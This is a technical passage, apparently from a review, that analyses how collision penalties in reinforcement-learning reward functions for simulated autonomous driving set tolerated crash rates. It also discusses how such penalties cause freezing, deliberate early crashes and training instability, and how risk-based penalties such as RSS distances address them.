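For the junction task, the equation is −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835. Driving is thus worthwhile as long as the agent completes about five crossings for every crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one crash every 110 metres. (The calculation counts half a crossing for the drive that ends in the crash.)

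In the task among pedestrians, driving breaks even at p = 0.962, or 25 successes per crash. The routes are about 40 metres long, so this is roughly one crash per kilometre. The paper's appendix lists the return for a crash as −515.71, but this seems to be an error, because the reward formula gives −2,342, which also fits the published value of p.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash statistics for American drivers. One of their benchmarks is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, which is for driving among pedestrians, an agent could crash about 2,000 times as often as this driver and still score higher by driving than by parking.

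The comparison makes the reward functions look somewhat worse than they are. The human figures include only crashes that the police recorded, while a simulator records every contact. A junction or a crowd is also more dangerous per metre than an average road. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, and crashing in one of every six attempts to cross a junction is unacceptable.

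The same equation shows how large a penalty would have to be. Let staying parked be worth 0, a successful trip +1 and a crash −C. Then

0 = p − (1 − p) × C, so C = p / (1 − p)

C is therefore the number of successful trips per crash at which driving breaks even. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States. If a trip is 10 km long, that is one crash in 80,000 trips, so C has to be about 80,000 for driving at that rate to break even. The paper also cites a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for the harder streets of San Francisco, which would put C at about 2,500.

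The collision penalty C needed to require the same safety per kilometre depends on how far the agent drives to earn each point. C has to be 800,000 if the agent earns one point for a 1 km trip, and 800 million if it earns one for every metre, as in the 2017 town-driving task.

Knox and colleagues also suggest setting the penalty by expressing every term of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure government agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger, a fatal crash would cancel out the benefit of 1.16 million trips. The penalty for an average crash would be much lower, since most crashes kill no one. This calculation doesn't settle the moral question of whether anyone should accept such a price.

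### Small penalties in recent work

The reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined date from 2017 to 2020. Many recent agents learn through self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive the other vehicles, and train on billions of simulated steps. Yet collision penalties in recent work still range from less than half the reward for arriving to a few times that reward, far below the 80,000 times that the human crash rate would require.

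Cornelisse and colleagues gave their 2025 agents 1 point for reaching the goal and took away 0.75 for a collision. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gave 25 points for success and took away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for the goal and took away 1 for a collision. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also gave 1 point for the goal and, in its most careful setting, took away 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed for a collision.

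The table converts these numbers into break-even points. It assumes that a parked car earns nothing and that a crash prevents arrival, and it ignores discounting and the smaller rewards along the way.

| Work | Goal | Collision | Successes per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Okhrin, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.4 |
| Li and Okhrin, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0.6 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
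| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rowe and colleagues, at 10 m/s | 1 | −4 | 4 |
| Human crash rate, 10 km trips | 1 | −80,000 | 80,000 |

The deterrent was even weaker for the 2025 agents than the table suggests, because a collision did not end their drive. An agent that hit another car once and then reached its goal still came out 0.25 points ahead, before discounting.

Yet these agents crash far less often than the break-even points allow. With rewards of +1 and −1, driving is worthwhile up to a crash rate of 50 per cent, but the 2026 agents trained by self-play alone had a collision rate of about 1 per cent when copies of the policy drove all the cars. Against replayed human traffic, which cannot react, the rate was 2.7 per cent.

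The gap is unsurprising because the indifference point compares driving with parking, while an agent on the road mostly chooses between careless and careful driving. If it brakes for a crossing vehicle, it loses a second or two but still earns its point at the goal, whereas a collision would lose it the point and incur the penalty. Because braking delays the agent so little, even a small penalty is enough to favor careful driving.

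The size of the penalty matters when an agent would miss its goal by taking the safe option. The 2025 agents had nine seconds to arrive, and those with distant goals sometimes tried to squeeze past other vehicles. If waiting would certainly make an agent late, and a crash would also keep it from arriving, squeezing through has the higher expected return for any crash risk below 57 per cent. With a penalty of 80,000, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 80,000.

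*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), provides some direct evidence on the effect of penalty size. They trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and drew a collision weight between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. A collision subtracts the weight multiplied by (1 + 0.1 × speed) from the vehicle's reward, and each waypoint adds 0.25 points. At 5 m/s, a vehicle with a weight of 0.1 therefore loses 0.15 points in a crash, less than it gains at a single waypoint. A crash ends the drive only for vehicles with a weight of at least 0.5, so the others can still collect rewards afterwards.

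Vehicles with very low weights did crash more. In 49 per cent of collisions between vehicles, one of the two had a weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Hitting the edge of the road had its own random weight. Vehicles with low weights hit the edge more often, but above a weight of 0.25 a higher penalty made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suspect this is because driving into the edge brings little benefit. A modest penalty may be enough to stop crashes that gain the agent nothing, but this is little evidence about crashes that save it time.

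None of these researchers presents the weights as a statement of acceptable risk, and most had other reasons for choosing them. Sisask and colleagues wanted traffic with both cautious and reckless drivers, and they tested their agents with the weights at the maximum. The 2025 agents are meant to populate simulations for testing other vehicles, where a designer may want some crashes. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the 2026 agents' reward simple so that any human-like behaviour would have to come from the human driving data they added. Li and Okhrin control risk mainly through a separate cost that training has to keep below a limit.

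Low penalties also help with learning. If the penalty is large, an agent that still drives badly may score worse by driving than by staying still, and then it learns not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a lenient reward function. In their view, the reward function should express the risk that people would tolerate on real roads, and any leniency should be a separate, temporary aid, such as a low penalty that rises to its true value during training. This seems right for a car that will carry passengers. If a researcher uses one number both to help the agent learn and to define good driving, nobody can tell from it how much risk the finished agent is supposed to take.

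### Penalties that depend on the crash

A fixed penalty gives the agent no reason to brake once a crash is unavoidable. Many designers therefore make the penalty grow with the car's speed at impact. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues add that penalty values chosen this way are better justified than a single number set by hand.

How much the agent gains by braking depends on the formula. The table compares a crash at 6 m/s with one at 3 m/s.

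| Reward function | Penalty at speed v (m/s) | At 6 m/s | At 3 m/s | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Rowe and colleagues | 3 + 0.1v | 3.6 | 3.3 | 8% |
| Sisask and colleagues, highest weight | 1 + 0.1v | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | 50 × (0.5 + 0.5v/6) | 50 | 37.5 | 25% |
| *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop* | 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | 36,500 | 9,500 | 74% |

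Halving a car's speed reduces its kinetic energy by 75 per cent, and only the quadratic formula reduces the penalty by close to that much. The penalty in the work by Rowe and colleagues hardly varies at town speeds. The constant part of each formula is still necessary, because without it an agent stuck behind an obstacle could push through at walking pace with almost no penalty.

All four graded formulas use only the speed of the agent's own car. If the car stops in the path of an oncoming lorry, the agent receives the smallest possible penalty for what may be a fatal crash. The penalty is also the same for hitting a person as for hitting a parked van at the same speed.

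Li and Okhrin use a more complete measure of harm in their separate risk cost. It starts from the change in speed that road user A undergoes in a collision with B:

Δv of A = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

The estimated harm rises with Δv along an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by less than 0.5 m/s, so nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian. If the car instead hits a stationary car of the same mass, each car's speed changes by 5 m/s.

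Their ordinary collision penalty is much cruder, since it depends only on what the car hits. It deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, whatever the speed. If the car has to choose between a 10 per cent risk of hitting a pedestrian and a 16 per cent risk of hitting a vehicle, the expected penalties are 1.5 and 1.6 points, so the reward favours endangering the pedestrian. A penalty of 20 for pedestrians would reverse the choice. The 2018 town-driving reward in Knox and colleagues' sample deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting an object such as a tree or pole.

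A penalty that rises steeply with speed can also make learning harder. With the quadratic penalty, two almost identical situations can differ by thousands of points in expected return if one of them leads to a fast crash, and such abrupt changes are hard for a neural network to learn. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* therefore trains separate estimates for collisions and for ordinary driving, each of which varies more smoothly, and combines them to recover the full value.

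## How large penalties change what the agent learns

The indifference point describes a finished policy. An agent still in training crashes often, so the large penalty needed to reach human crash rates can make moving a bad choice before the agent has had time to improve.

### Freezing

Cornelisse and colleagues explain in an appendix to their 2025 work how penalties can cause freezing, a failure in which a car learns to stay on the road by not moving. Their simulator can let cars drive on after a collision, with a penalty each time they hit another car or the edge of the road. A car that steers and accelerates at random hits something far more often than it reaches its goal, so most of its actions turn out worse than the value function estimated. These actions get negative advantages, and training makes them less likely, especially acceleration.

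The effect persists even though the value function soon adapts. Once the value function predicts crashes, a crash no longer produces a large negative advantage, but braking produces a positive one, so training makes braking even more likely. A stationary car also gathers no more driving experience, so the agent never learns that better steering would have prevented the crashes.

A small calculation shows how low the threshold can be. Suppose a beginner crashes in 90 per cent of its drives, reaches the goal in 5 per cent and runs out of time in the rest. If the goal is worth 1 point and a crash loses C points, then

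expected return from driving = 0.05 × 1 − 0.9 × C

Standing still returns 0, so it is better than driving when the penalty is above 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. This limit rises as the agent improves. The last row of the table uses the success and collision rates of the 2025 agents after training, and the other rows are invented.

| Driver | Reaches goal | Crashes | Largest penalty at which driving beats standing still |
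|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 90% | 0.056 |
| Improving | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Competent | 90% | 8% | 11 |
| 2025 agents | 99.4% | 0.5% | 199 |

The 2025 agents lost 0.75 points for a collision, about 13 times the beginner's limit, and still learned to drive. The calculation behind that limit compares only two complete policies, random driving and standing still, whereas training adjusts individual actions. If steering slightly left avoids a kerb, that action has a positive advantage even when driving as a whole has a negative expected return. The task probably helped too, because every goal was within nine seconds' drive and training excluded only cars with less than two metres to go. Even a random driver must therefore have reached some goals by accident.

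Cornelisse and colleagues recommend ensuring that agents get enough positive rewards early in training. One way is to raise the entropy coefficient, a setting that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, so that more cars reach their goals by chance. Another is to remove a crashed car from the scene without penalising it. A crash then returns 0, the same as standing still, so at first only accidental arrivals at a goal change the policy.

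In the main experiments, the penalties stayed in place and cars could continue after a collision. Across 10,000 unseen scenes, only 0.14 per cent of cars neither reached their goal nor hit anything, and a frozen car would fall into this group. With modest penalties, the agents thus avoided freezing, but they still crashed about once every 30 minutes of driving, far more often than human drivers do.

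Saleem and Kim (2026) report a milder case in *CORAL*. They trained a comparison agent with fixed rewards for speed, lane keeping, heading and collision avoidance. On its first routes, only 10 to 20 metres long, it succeeded in two of 20 test drives and crashed in four. In the other 14, it got stuck or ran out of time. The collision penalty may not have been the only cause, since the agent also had to learn to drive from camera images.

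### Crashing to escape penalties

Designers often try to prevent freezing by penalising the car for standing still or taking too long, but this can lead it to crash instead. Once every step loses points, a crash that ends the episode can lose fewer points than continuing, as it did for the car behind the van. An agent early in training faces this problem on every drive because it cannot yet reach its goal. Training then makes quick crashes more likely, and the drives become too short for the agent to find its goal.

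What a car learns from a repeated penalty depends partly on how it can make the penalty stop. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (2026) uses one small penalty for remaining idle and another for every time step. The car can avoid the idle penalty by moving, but the time penalty continues until the drive ends, whether the car parks or crashes.

In Saleem and Kim's own agent, the idle penalty begins after the car has stood still for 1.75 seconds, grows to 1 point per step over the next four seconds, and does not apply at a red light. Its effect depends on the other rewards, because a stationary car that points along its route still collects the full reward for route following. With the weights for the first stage of training, such a car loses a net 0.8 points per step. In the last stage, route following weighs more and the idle penalty less,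 so the same car gains a net 0.25 points per step until the simulator declares it stuck. Its only strong reason to move is then the bonus for arriving, which is more than 1,000 points in that stage.

The designers of highway-env, a popular set of simple driving simulations, deal with the problem by forbidding negative rewards. In most of its environments the reward is

r = a × (speed as a fraction of the permitted range) − b × (1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0)

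The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, part of the software's documentation, explains that all rewards are then shifted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without this change, an agent that had found no satisfactory way to drive might prefer to end the episode by crashing. With it, no step can lose points, so the agent can never gain by ending the episode early.

The documentation also notes that shifting and scaling leave the best policy unchanged. This is true when all episodes have the same length, but it fails when a crash cuts an episode short. Take a = 1, b = 4 and a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose that a car at minimum speed never crashes, and that a car at full speed crashes with probability p at each step. With the original reward, the slow car earns nothing, so full speed is better whenever p is below 25 per cent. Normalising means adding 4 and dividing by 5. The slow car now earns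 0.8 per step, which is worth 80 points over an unlimited drive, and the value of driving at full speed is

(1 − 0.8p) / (0.01 + 0.99p)

This exceeds 80 only if p is below 0.25 per cent. The shift has made the agent a hundred times less tolerant of risk, even though the designer did not change the collision weight.

The parking task is an exception to highway-env's rule. Its reward is the negative of the distance between the car's current state and the desired one, with a further penalty for a collision, so it is never positive. An agent that has not yet learned to park would again gain from any event that ended the episode.

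### How very large penalties distort training

Even if the agent keeps driving, a very large penalty makes the value function harder to train. The network usually learns by reducing the square of its errors, so the largest errors dominate. Suppose a crash loses 80,000 points and arriving earns 1. A 1 per cent error in the value of a crash gives a squared error of 800², or 640,000, while an error of half a point in the value of arriving gives only 0.25. Training will therefore adjust the network almost entirely to predict crashes better, and the network may learn little about which route or speed gets the car to its goal.

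Rare crashes also make the returns noisy. If one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, this penalty lowers the average return by 80 points. But a batch of 1,000 drives has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash and about a 26 per cent chance of containing two or more. The measured loss may be 0 points per drive in one batch and 160 in the next, even though the policy has not changed. To measure the average return to within 0.1 points, the designer would need about 640 million drives. Penalties for dangerous proximity occur much more often, so this problem affects them less.

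PPO limits the damage but creates another problem. Many implementations, including the one Cornelisse and colleagues used, rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one action in a batch of 1,000 leads to a crash. Of the others, about half have an advantage of +0.5 and half −0.5, depending on how much progress they bring. The table shows how rescaling changes these advantages.

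| Advantage of the crash | Crash after rescaling | Gap between good and bad ordinary actions after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −17 | 1.7 |
| −1,000 | −32 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 less than doubles the pressure to avoid the crash, but it cuts the pressure to make progress to about a fiftieth of what it was. A huge penalty therefore works mainly by weakening the other goals.

Reward normalisation divides all rewards by a running estimate of their typical size, which keeps the numbers in a range that neural networks handle well. It does not correct the imbalance between large penalties and smaller rewards, because dividing them all by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged.

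Clipping changes the ratio because it cuts off everything beyond a limit. Saleem and Kim clip the ordinary reward to between −10 and 10 per step but exempt crashes and arrivals. Without the exemption, clipping would cut their crash penalty from 60 points to 10, and the agent would no longer learn from the weight the designer chose.

### Pruning crashes from the agent's experience

Designers can also reduce the number of crashes an agent encounters instead of changing the penalty for them. They may end the episode at the crash, steer a search away from actions that lead to one, or block dangerous actions. Each method rules out some possible futures and leaves different gaps in what the agent learns.

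Ending the episode at a crash removes everything after it from the training data. This saves computation, since an untrained agent that has left the road mostly produces useless experience. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that agents allowed to continue after collisions have to explore a much larger range of situations. But if the simulator removes cars at their first collision, most disappear early in training within ten steps, or one second of a nine-second scene. The agent then sees very little of the later part of the drive until it has learned to survive the beginning. Restarting so many episodes also slows the simulator down. The agent also never learns what to do after a minor collision, such as staying where it is instead of driving off.

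Some designers also end episodes before anything irreversible has happened. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) ends a vehicle's episode as soon as its goal lies behind it. This spares the agent thousands of early drives in the wrong direction and prevents abrupt swerves across lanes just before the goal. It also means the agent cannot learn to turn back after missing its goal, which matters little on a motorway but would matter in a town.

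Saleem and Kim tighten the limits gradually to try to preserve some experience of recovery. In their first stage, a car may spend 7.5 seconds off the road before the episode ends, and in the last stage only 0.9 seconds. The agent can therefore practise steering back onto the road early in training, but later has to avoid leaving it.

In tree search, pruning happens while the car is deciding what to do. A planner simulates many short futures from the present situation and keeps track of how well each candidate action turns out. Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, apply this to vehicles on a motorway without lanes. Leaving out the neural network for the moment, the planner next simulates the action with the highest score:

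score = average result + C × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of simulations so far, and n is the number that started with this action. The second part is largest for actions the planner has rarely tried, so one bad result does not permanently rule out an action.

Suppose C is 1, braking averages 0.8, and accelerating averages −0.5 after five attempts because most of them ended in a crash. After 1,000 simulations, accelerating scores −0.5 + √(6.9/5), or 0.68, and braking still scores higher, at 0.88. The planner has spent the other 995 simulations on braking. This saves a lot of computation, but five attempts may be too few to discover whether accelerating is safe when followed by exactly the right steering.

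Peridis and colleagues make the crash penalty depend on how far ahead the crash occurs. The penalty is −D/n, where D is a constant and n here is the simulated step in which the crash occurs. With D at 10, the agent loses 10 points for a crash in the first step and 1 point for a crash in the tenth, 2.5 seconds ahead. They reason that later crashes are less likely to happen. The simulation assumes that all other vehicles keep their speed and direction, so its predictions become less reliable with time. The drawback is that an unavoidable crash receives only a small penalty until it is close.

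The planner needed enough simulations for the pruning to be safe. When it considered the vehicles behind as well as those in front, running 30 or 50 simulations per decision led to collisions, but running 500 led to none at any of three traffic densities. Adding a neural network that suggested promising actions reduced the number needed in the lightest traffic to 100.

Peridis and colleagues trained the network on the decisions of the search, which does not itself change any policy. For each situation, the training data included only the action that the search finally chose. Without the search, the network caused more collisions than the planner did with enough simulations. Peridis and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate training and to randomness in the search. Another likely reason is that the training data did not indicate how bad the rejected actions were.

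Blocking prevents the agent from taking dangerous actions at all. A separate program, often called a shield, checks each action with a rule or a model of the car. For example, suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 10.5 metres from a stopped van and needs 10 metres to brake to a halt. If it keeps its speed for another tenth of a second, only 9.5 metres will remain, so the shield allows only braking. The agent can then train without crashing, at least as long as the model is right, which is particularly valuable in a real car. The size of the collision penalty also hardly matters.

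An agent trained with a shield has no experience of the actions that the shield blocks, so its value function does not learn to rate them as bad. If the designer removes the shield after training, the policy may choose those actions. If the shield overestimates the grip on an icy road, the agent will not have learned to brake earlier by itself. A shield that is too strict can also block a certain kind of safe gap in traffic every time, so the agent never learns to use it.

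Milder forms of blocking are common. Distelzweig and colleagues' planner considers only paths that stay on the road and within the speed limit. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) found that an agent free to choose any steering angle learned to turn the wheel from one extreme to the other in a twentieth of a second, or 18,000 degrees per second. They let it choose the wheel's turning speed instead, up to 700 degrees per second. This limit rules out impossible actions rather than dangerous ones, but it has the same advantage over a penalty because the agent cannot exceed it to earn another reward.

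### Over-cautious agents

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) provides the simplest evidence that a collision penalty alone is not enough. It compares its own reward with fourteen others in one of CARLA's towns, using the same network for all. Two agents received only a penalty for collisions. Another reward, LORD, penalises scenes that resemble a description of an undesirable state. The table shows these agents beside some that also had a reward for speed.

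| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Routes completed without collision |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, first algorithm | 0.37 | 0% |
| Collision penalty only, second algorithm | 0.43 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 | 0% |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.9 | 67% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 | 97% |
| DriveMind without its reward for speed and vehicle control | 0.58 | 0% |

The agents with only a collision penalty covered an average of 5 and 15 metres per drive. They rarely hit anything hard, only because they hardly moved. They got no reward for driving, so standing still was the best possible policy however small the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues describe a different kind of freezing, in which an agent early in training misses a reward it could later have earned.

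The two versions of LORD give the clearest comparison. Adding a speed reward was enough to turn a stationary agent into one that completed most of its routes, but its average speed at impact also rose from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h. Wasif and colleagues regard the collapse in the last row as proof that the missing term is a critical safety veto, but that term also contains the speed reward, and the agent's average speed of 0.58 km/h suggests that it mainly lacked a reason to move. Rewarding progress does not always prevent this, since one of the other agents had rewards for progress and overtaking and still averaged only 1.25 km/h.

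Lee and Kong test a situation where the car cannot stay safe by stopping. A simulated car enters a slippery three-lane road at about 70 km/h, and a sideways force on its rear makes it skid. The agent has to regain control and steer around one or two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. At every step, it receives one reward for distance from obstacles and the road edge, one for progress, and one for stability, comfort and staying near its original path. It also gains 50 points for regaining control and loses 50 for hitting something, leaving the road or spinning.

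The agent succeeded in 81.8 per cent of 500 tests when the three rewards had weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Lee and Kong then changed one weight at a time, retrained the agent and ran 100 tests for each setting.

| Changed weight | Lower value | Success | Higher value | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles (0.8) | 0.4 | 78% | 1.2 | 65% |
| Progress (0.2) | 0.1 | 59% | 0.3 | 73% |
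| Stability, comfort and path (0.2) | 0.1 | 38% | 0.3 | 66% |

Raising the safety weight by 50% lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, while halving it made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Lee and Kong suggest that too strong a safety term makes the agent overly conservative during the skid. The result is striking because an agent trained with more weight on distance from obstacles was less likely to get the car past them safely and back under control.

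The collision penalty stayed at 50 points throughout, so this is not a direct test of it. A higher weight on distance makes the penalty relatively smaller. At ten metres from the nearest obstacle, the car earns 0.4 points per step with the original weight and 0.6 with the higher one, so a crash cancels out 125 steps of this reward with the original weight but only 83 with the higher one. The agent may have failed more often because it was too cautious or because the crash penalty had become relatively smaller. Every change to the other weights also lowered the success rate, and halving the weight on stability did by far the most harm. The safest conclusion is that the balance between the terms mattered more than the strength of the safety term alone.

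A larger penalty may also bring no measurable improvement in safety. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), one of five collision weights produced a collision rate of 0.1 in medium traffic, and the other four produced no collisions. When several weights already eliminate all collisions in a test, the test can't show whether a higher weight makes the agent safer, but the higher weight may well make the agent drive more slowly.

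### Raising the penalty during training

The right penalty for learning depends on the agent's current skill, as the limits of 0.056 for a beginner and 199 for a trained agent show. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its true value during training. Because the reduction is temporary, the policy that counts as best at the end of training is the same as if the full penalty had applied from the start.

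Several designers have adopted such schedules. *MILER* (2026) starts with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving and raises them steadily over the first 2 per cent of training, with the stated aim of keeping the agent from learning to stand still. According to Saleem and Kim, an earlier method called CuRLA adds its collision penalty only partway through training. Neither example isolates the effect of the schedule, which would require training the same agent with and without it and changing nothing else.

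Qiu and colleagues come closer to such a test. At the start of training, their vehicles lose 1 point for an at-fault collision, and by the end they lose 2.69. Meanwhile, the reward for progress falls to zero, and the 3.3-point reward for reaching the goal increasingly depends on arriving at the right speed and angle. The collision penalty grows from 30 per cent of the reward for a perfect arrival to 82 per cent.

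In tests on 512 recorded scenes from German motorways, the full method succeeded in 96.3 per cent of cases, and the version without its training schedules in 83.9 per cent. That version also hit the edge of the road more often, in 7.8 per cent of cases instead of 1.2. But the schedules change the traffic as well as the rewards, adding denser traffic and more lane changes late in training, so the benefit may have come from either change.

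The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The results list the removal of three components, in this order: a more cautious variant of PPO, a method for balancing busy and quiet scenes, and the schedules. If each version lacks only one component, the schedules raise success by about 12 percentage points. If the removals accumulate, the schedules add only 3.4 points, because success had already dropped to 87.3 per cent before they were removed. In that case, removing them also reduced collisions between vehicles from 3.7 to 2.3 per cent.

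A changing penalty also makes training less stable, because the value function's estimates of what a crash loses become outdated. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this problem in an agent that trained first without a collision penalty and then with one that gradually rose. Its remedy was to store the agent's successful past experiences and encourage the agent to repeat the same actions in those situations. Qiu and colleagues use their more cautious variant of PPO for a similar reason, since standard PPO can overshoot when the rewards and the traffic change together. Success fell to 91.9 per cent with standard PPO.

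Saleem and Kim's training schedule has the strongest results, but it does not follow Knox and colleagues' proposal. It lengthens the routes in five stages while changing the weights of five rewards. With both the route and weight changes, the agent reached its goal in all 20 tests at the final stage. In a separate comparison, success fell to 55 per cent without either change, and removing just one also made results worse. However, the agent met no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the weight called "safety", which rises from 0.6 to 0.9, mainly concerns driving at a suitable speed for each bend.

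The penalty for a crash stays at 60 points throughout, while the bonus for arriving grows with the stage and the length of the route, from 75–80 points to 1,040–1,560. The crash penalty therefore shrinks from about three-quarters of the bonus to about a twentieth, which is the opposite of what Knox and colleagues recommend. The schedule supports teaching a beginner simple tasks first, but it is not evidence for raising the crash penalty.

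Designers can also make early training easier without changing the penalty. In the 2021 work on merging, agents that first learned in lighter traffic learned faster in heavy traffic and drove at up to 22 m/s, compared with 18 m/s for agents that started in heavy traffic. Knox and colleagues mention a good starting policy as an alternative to leniency. An agent that already drives fairly well crashes less often, so it can face a larger penalty from the beginning without freezing.

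None of these experiments raises the penalty anywhere near 80,000 times the reward for a trip. The 2025 agents crash in 0.5 per cent of their short scenes, so raising their penalty past 199 points would make standing still the better choice again. A gradual increase gives the agent time to improve, but it can only delay freezing unless the crash rate falls as fast as the penalty rises. Knox and colleagues would not count freezing at that point as a failure of the reward function, because an agent that crashes more often than people would tolerate should stay parked.

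## Penalising danger before the crash

If a collision penalty applies only at impact, a car that passes a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare gets the same reward as one that leaves a metre and a half, or more if the closer path is shorter. Suppose one close pass in 200 ends in a crash that loses 50 points. A close pass then loses 0.25 points on average, but 199 times out of 200 the agent gets no signal that it did anything wrong. A penalty of 0.25 points for every close pass gives the same average loss, and the agent receives it every time, as soon as it steers too close.

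The value function can learn to assign low values to situations that precede crashes, but this takes many crashes. Those values must also spread back from the impact to the moment when the car should have braked, often dozens of steps earlier. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues argue that an impact penalty therefore does not address the risk of earlier actions, and that adjusting the reward weights does not fully solve the problem. They instead penalise danger at every step, which requires a way to measure it.

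### Time to collision and safe distance

Time to collision is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car following another in the same lane,

time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

If a car travels at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and the time to collision is six seconds. Time to collision does not capture the danger of tailgating. If both cars travel at 15 m/s with two metres between them, the gap is not shrinking and the time to collision is infinite, but if the front car brakes hard, the car behind will almost certainly hit it.

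Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers this case with a minimum distance based on worst-case braking. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. RSS requires that a car never cause a collision and that it be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not require that a car never be in a collision, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted rules that engineers can check by proof, because showing a rate of one death per billion hours by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. As Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the rules mainly specify conditions a car must meet rather than how to drive, and a theorem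 guarantees that cars meeting them avoid collisions.

For a car following another, the worst case is that the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates as hard as possible during its reaction time ρ and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − u² / (2·b_max)

where v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, a the follower's maximum acceleration, b_min the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and b_max the leader's hardest braking.

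To calculate a safe following distance, Abouelazm and colleagues assume that the follower accelerates at 6 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 4 m/s, the follower covers 1.5 metres and reaches 5.8 m/s before it starts braking. It then takes 5.8²/8, or 4.2 metres, to stop, while the leader takes 4²/16, or 1 metre. The safe distance is 1.5 + 4.2 − 1, or about 4.7 metres. For a stationary obstacle it is 5.7 metres. For a vehicle approaching head-on at the same speed it is about 11 metres, since both vehicles have to stop.

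### Turning a distance into a penalty

Abouelazm and colleagues convert the safe distance into a penalty between 0 and 1 that applies at every step. If we consider only the gap ahead, g, and the safe distance, r, the penalty for following another car is

penalty = 1 / (1 + (g/r)⁴)⁴

| Gap at 4 m/s | Share of the safe distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0% | 1 |
| 2.3 m | 50% | 0.78 |
| 3.5 m | 75% | 0.33 |
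| 4.7 m | 100% | 0.06 |
| 5.8 m | 125% | 0.007 |

The full formula includes a similar term for sideways distance, which matters most when vehicles approach head-on or the car passes an obstacle. This penalty makes up half of the risk term. The other half is a penalty of the same shape, but with clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways at any speed.

When paths cross at a junction, time to collision replaces the safe distance. This is the time until circles drawn around the two vehicles would touch if both accelerated towards each other as hard as they could. The penalty is −log₁₀(time to collision / 7), limited to between 0 and 1. It is 0 at seven seconds or more, 0.54 at two seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. If several vehicles are near, only the most dangerous one counts.

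At a gap of 2.3 metres, the whole risk term deducts about 0.4 points per step. The car earns 0.67 points per step for progress at 4 m/s, so it still makes a net gain while tailgating. But if it drops back to six metres at the same speed, it keeps the full progress reward and loses almost nothing to the risk term. A penalty applied only on impact doesn't give the car this immediate reason to drop back.

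The guarantee no longer holds when RSS is used this way. The theorem covers cars that always keep the safe distance, but this agent is only penalised for coming closer, and may do so whenever the reward for extra progress exceeds the penalty.

### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

To test the risk term, Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents in CARLA at seven junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three others. They placed vehicles and obstacles at random and varied the traffic density, defined as a share of the maximum number each scene could hold. The first version of the reward covered traffic rules and progress, the second added driving style and comfort, and the complete version added risk.

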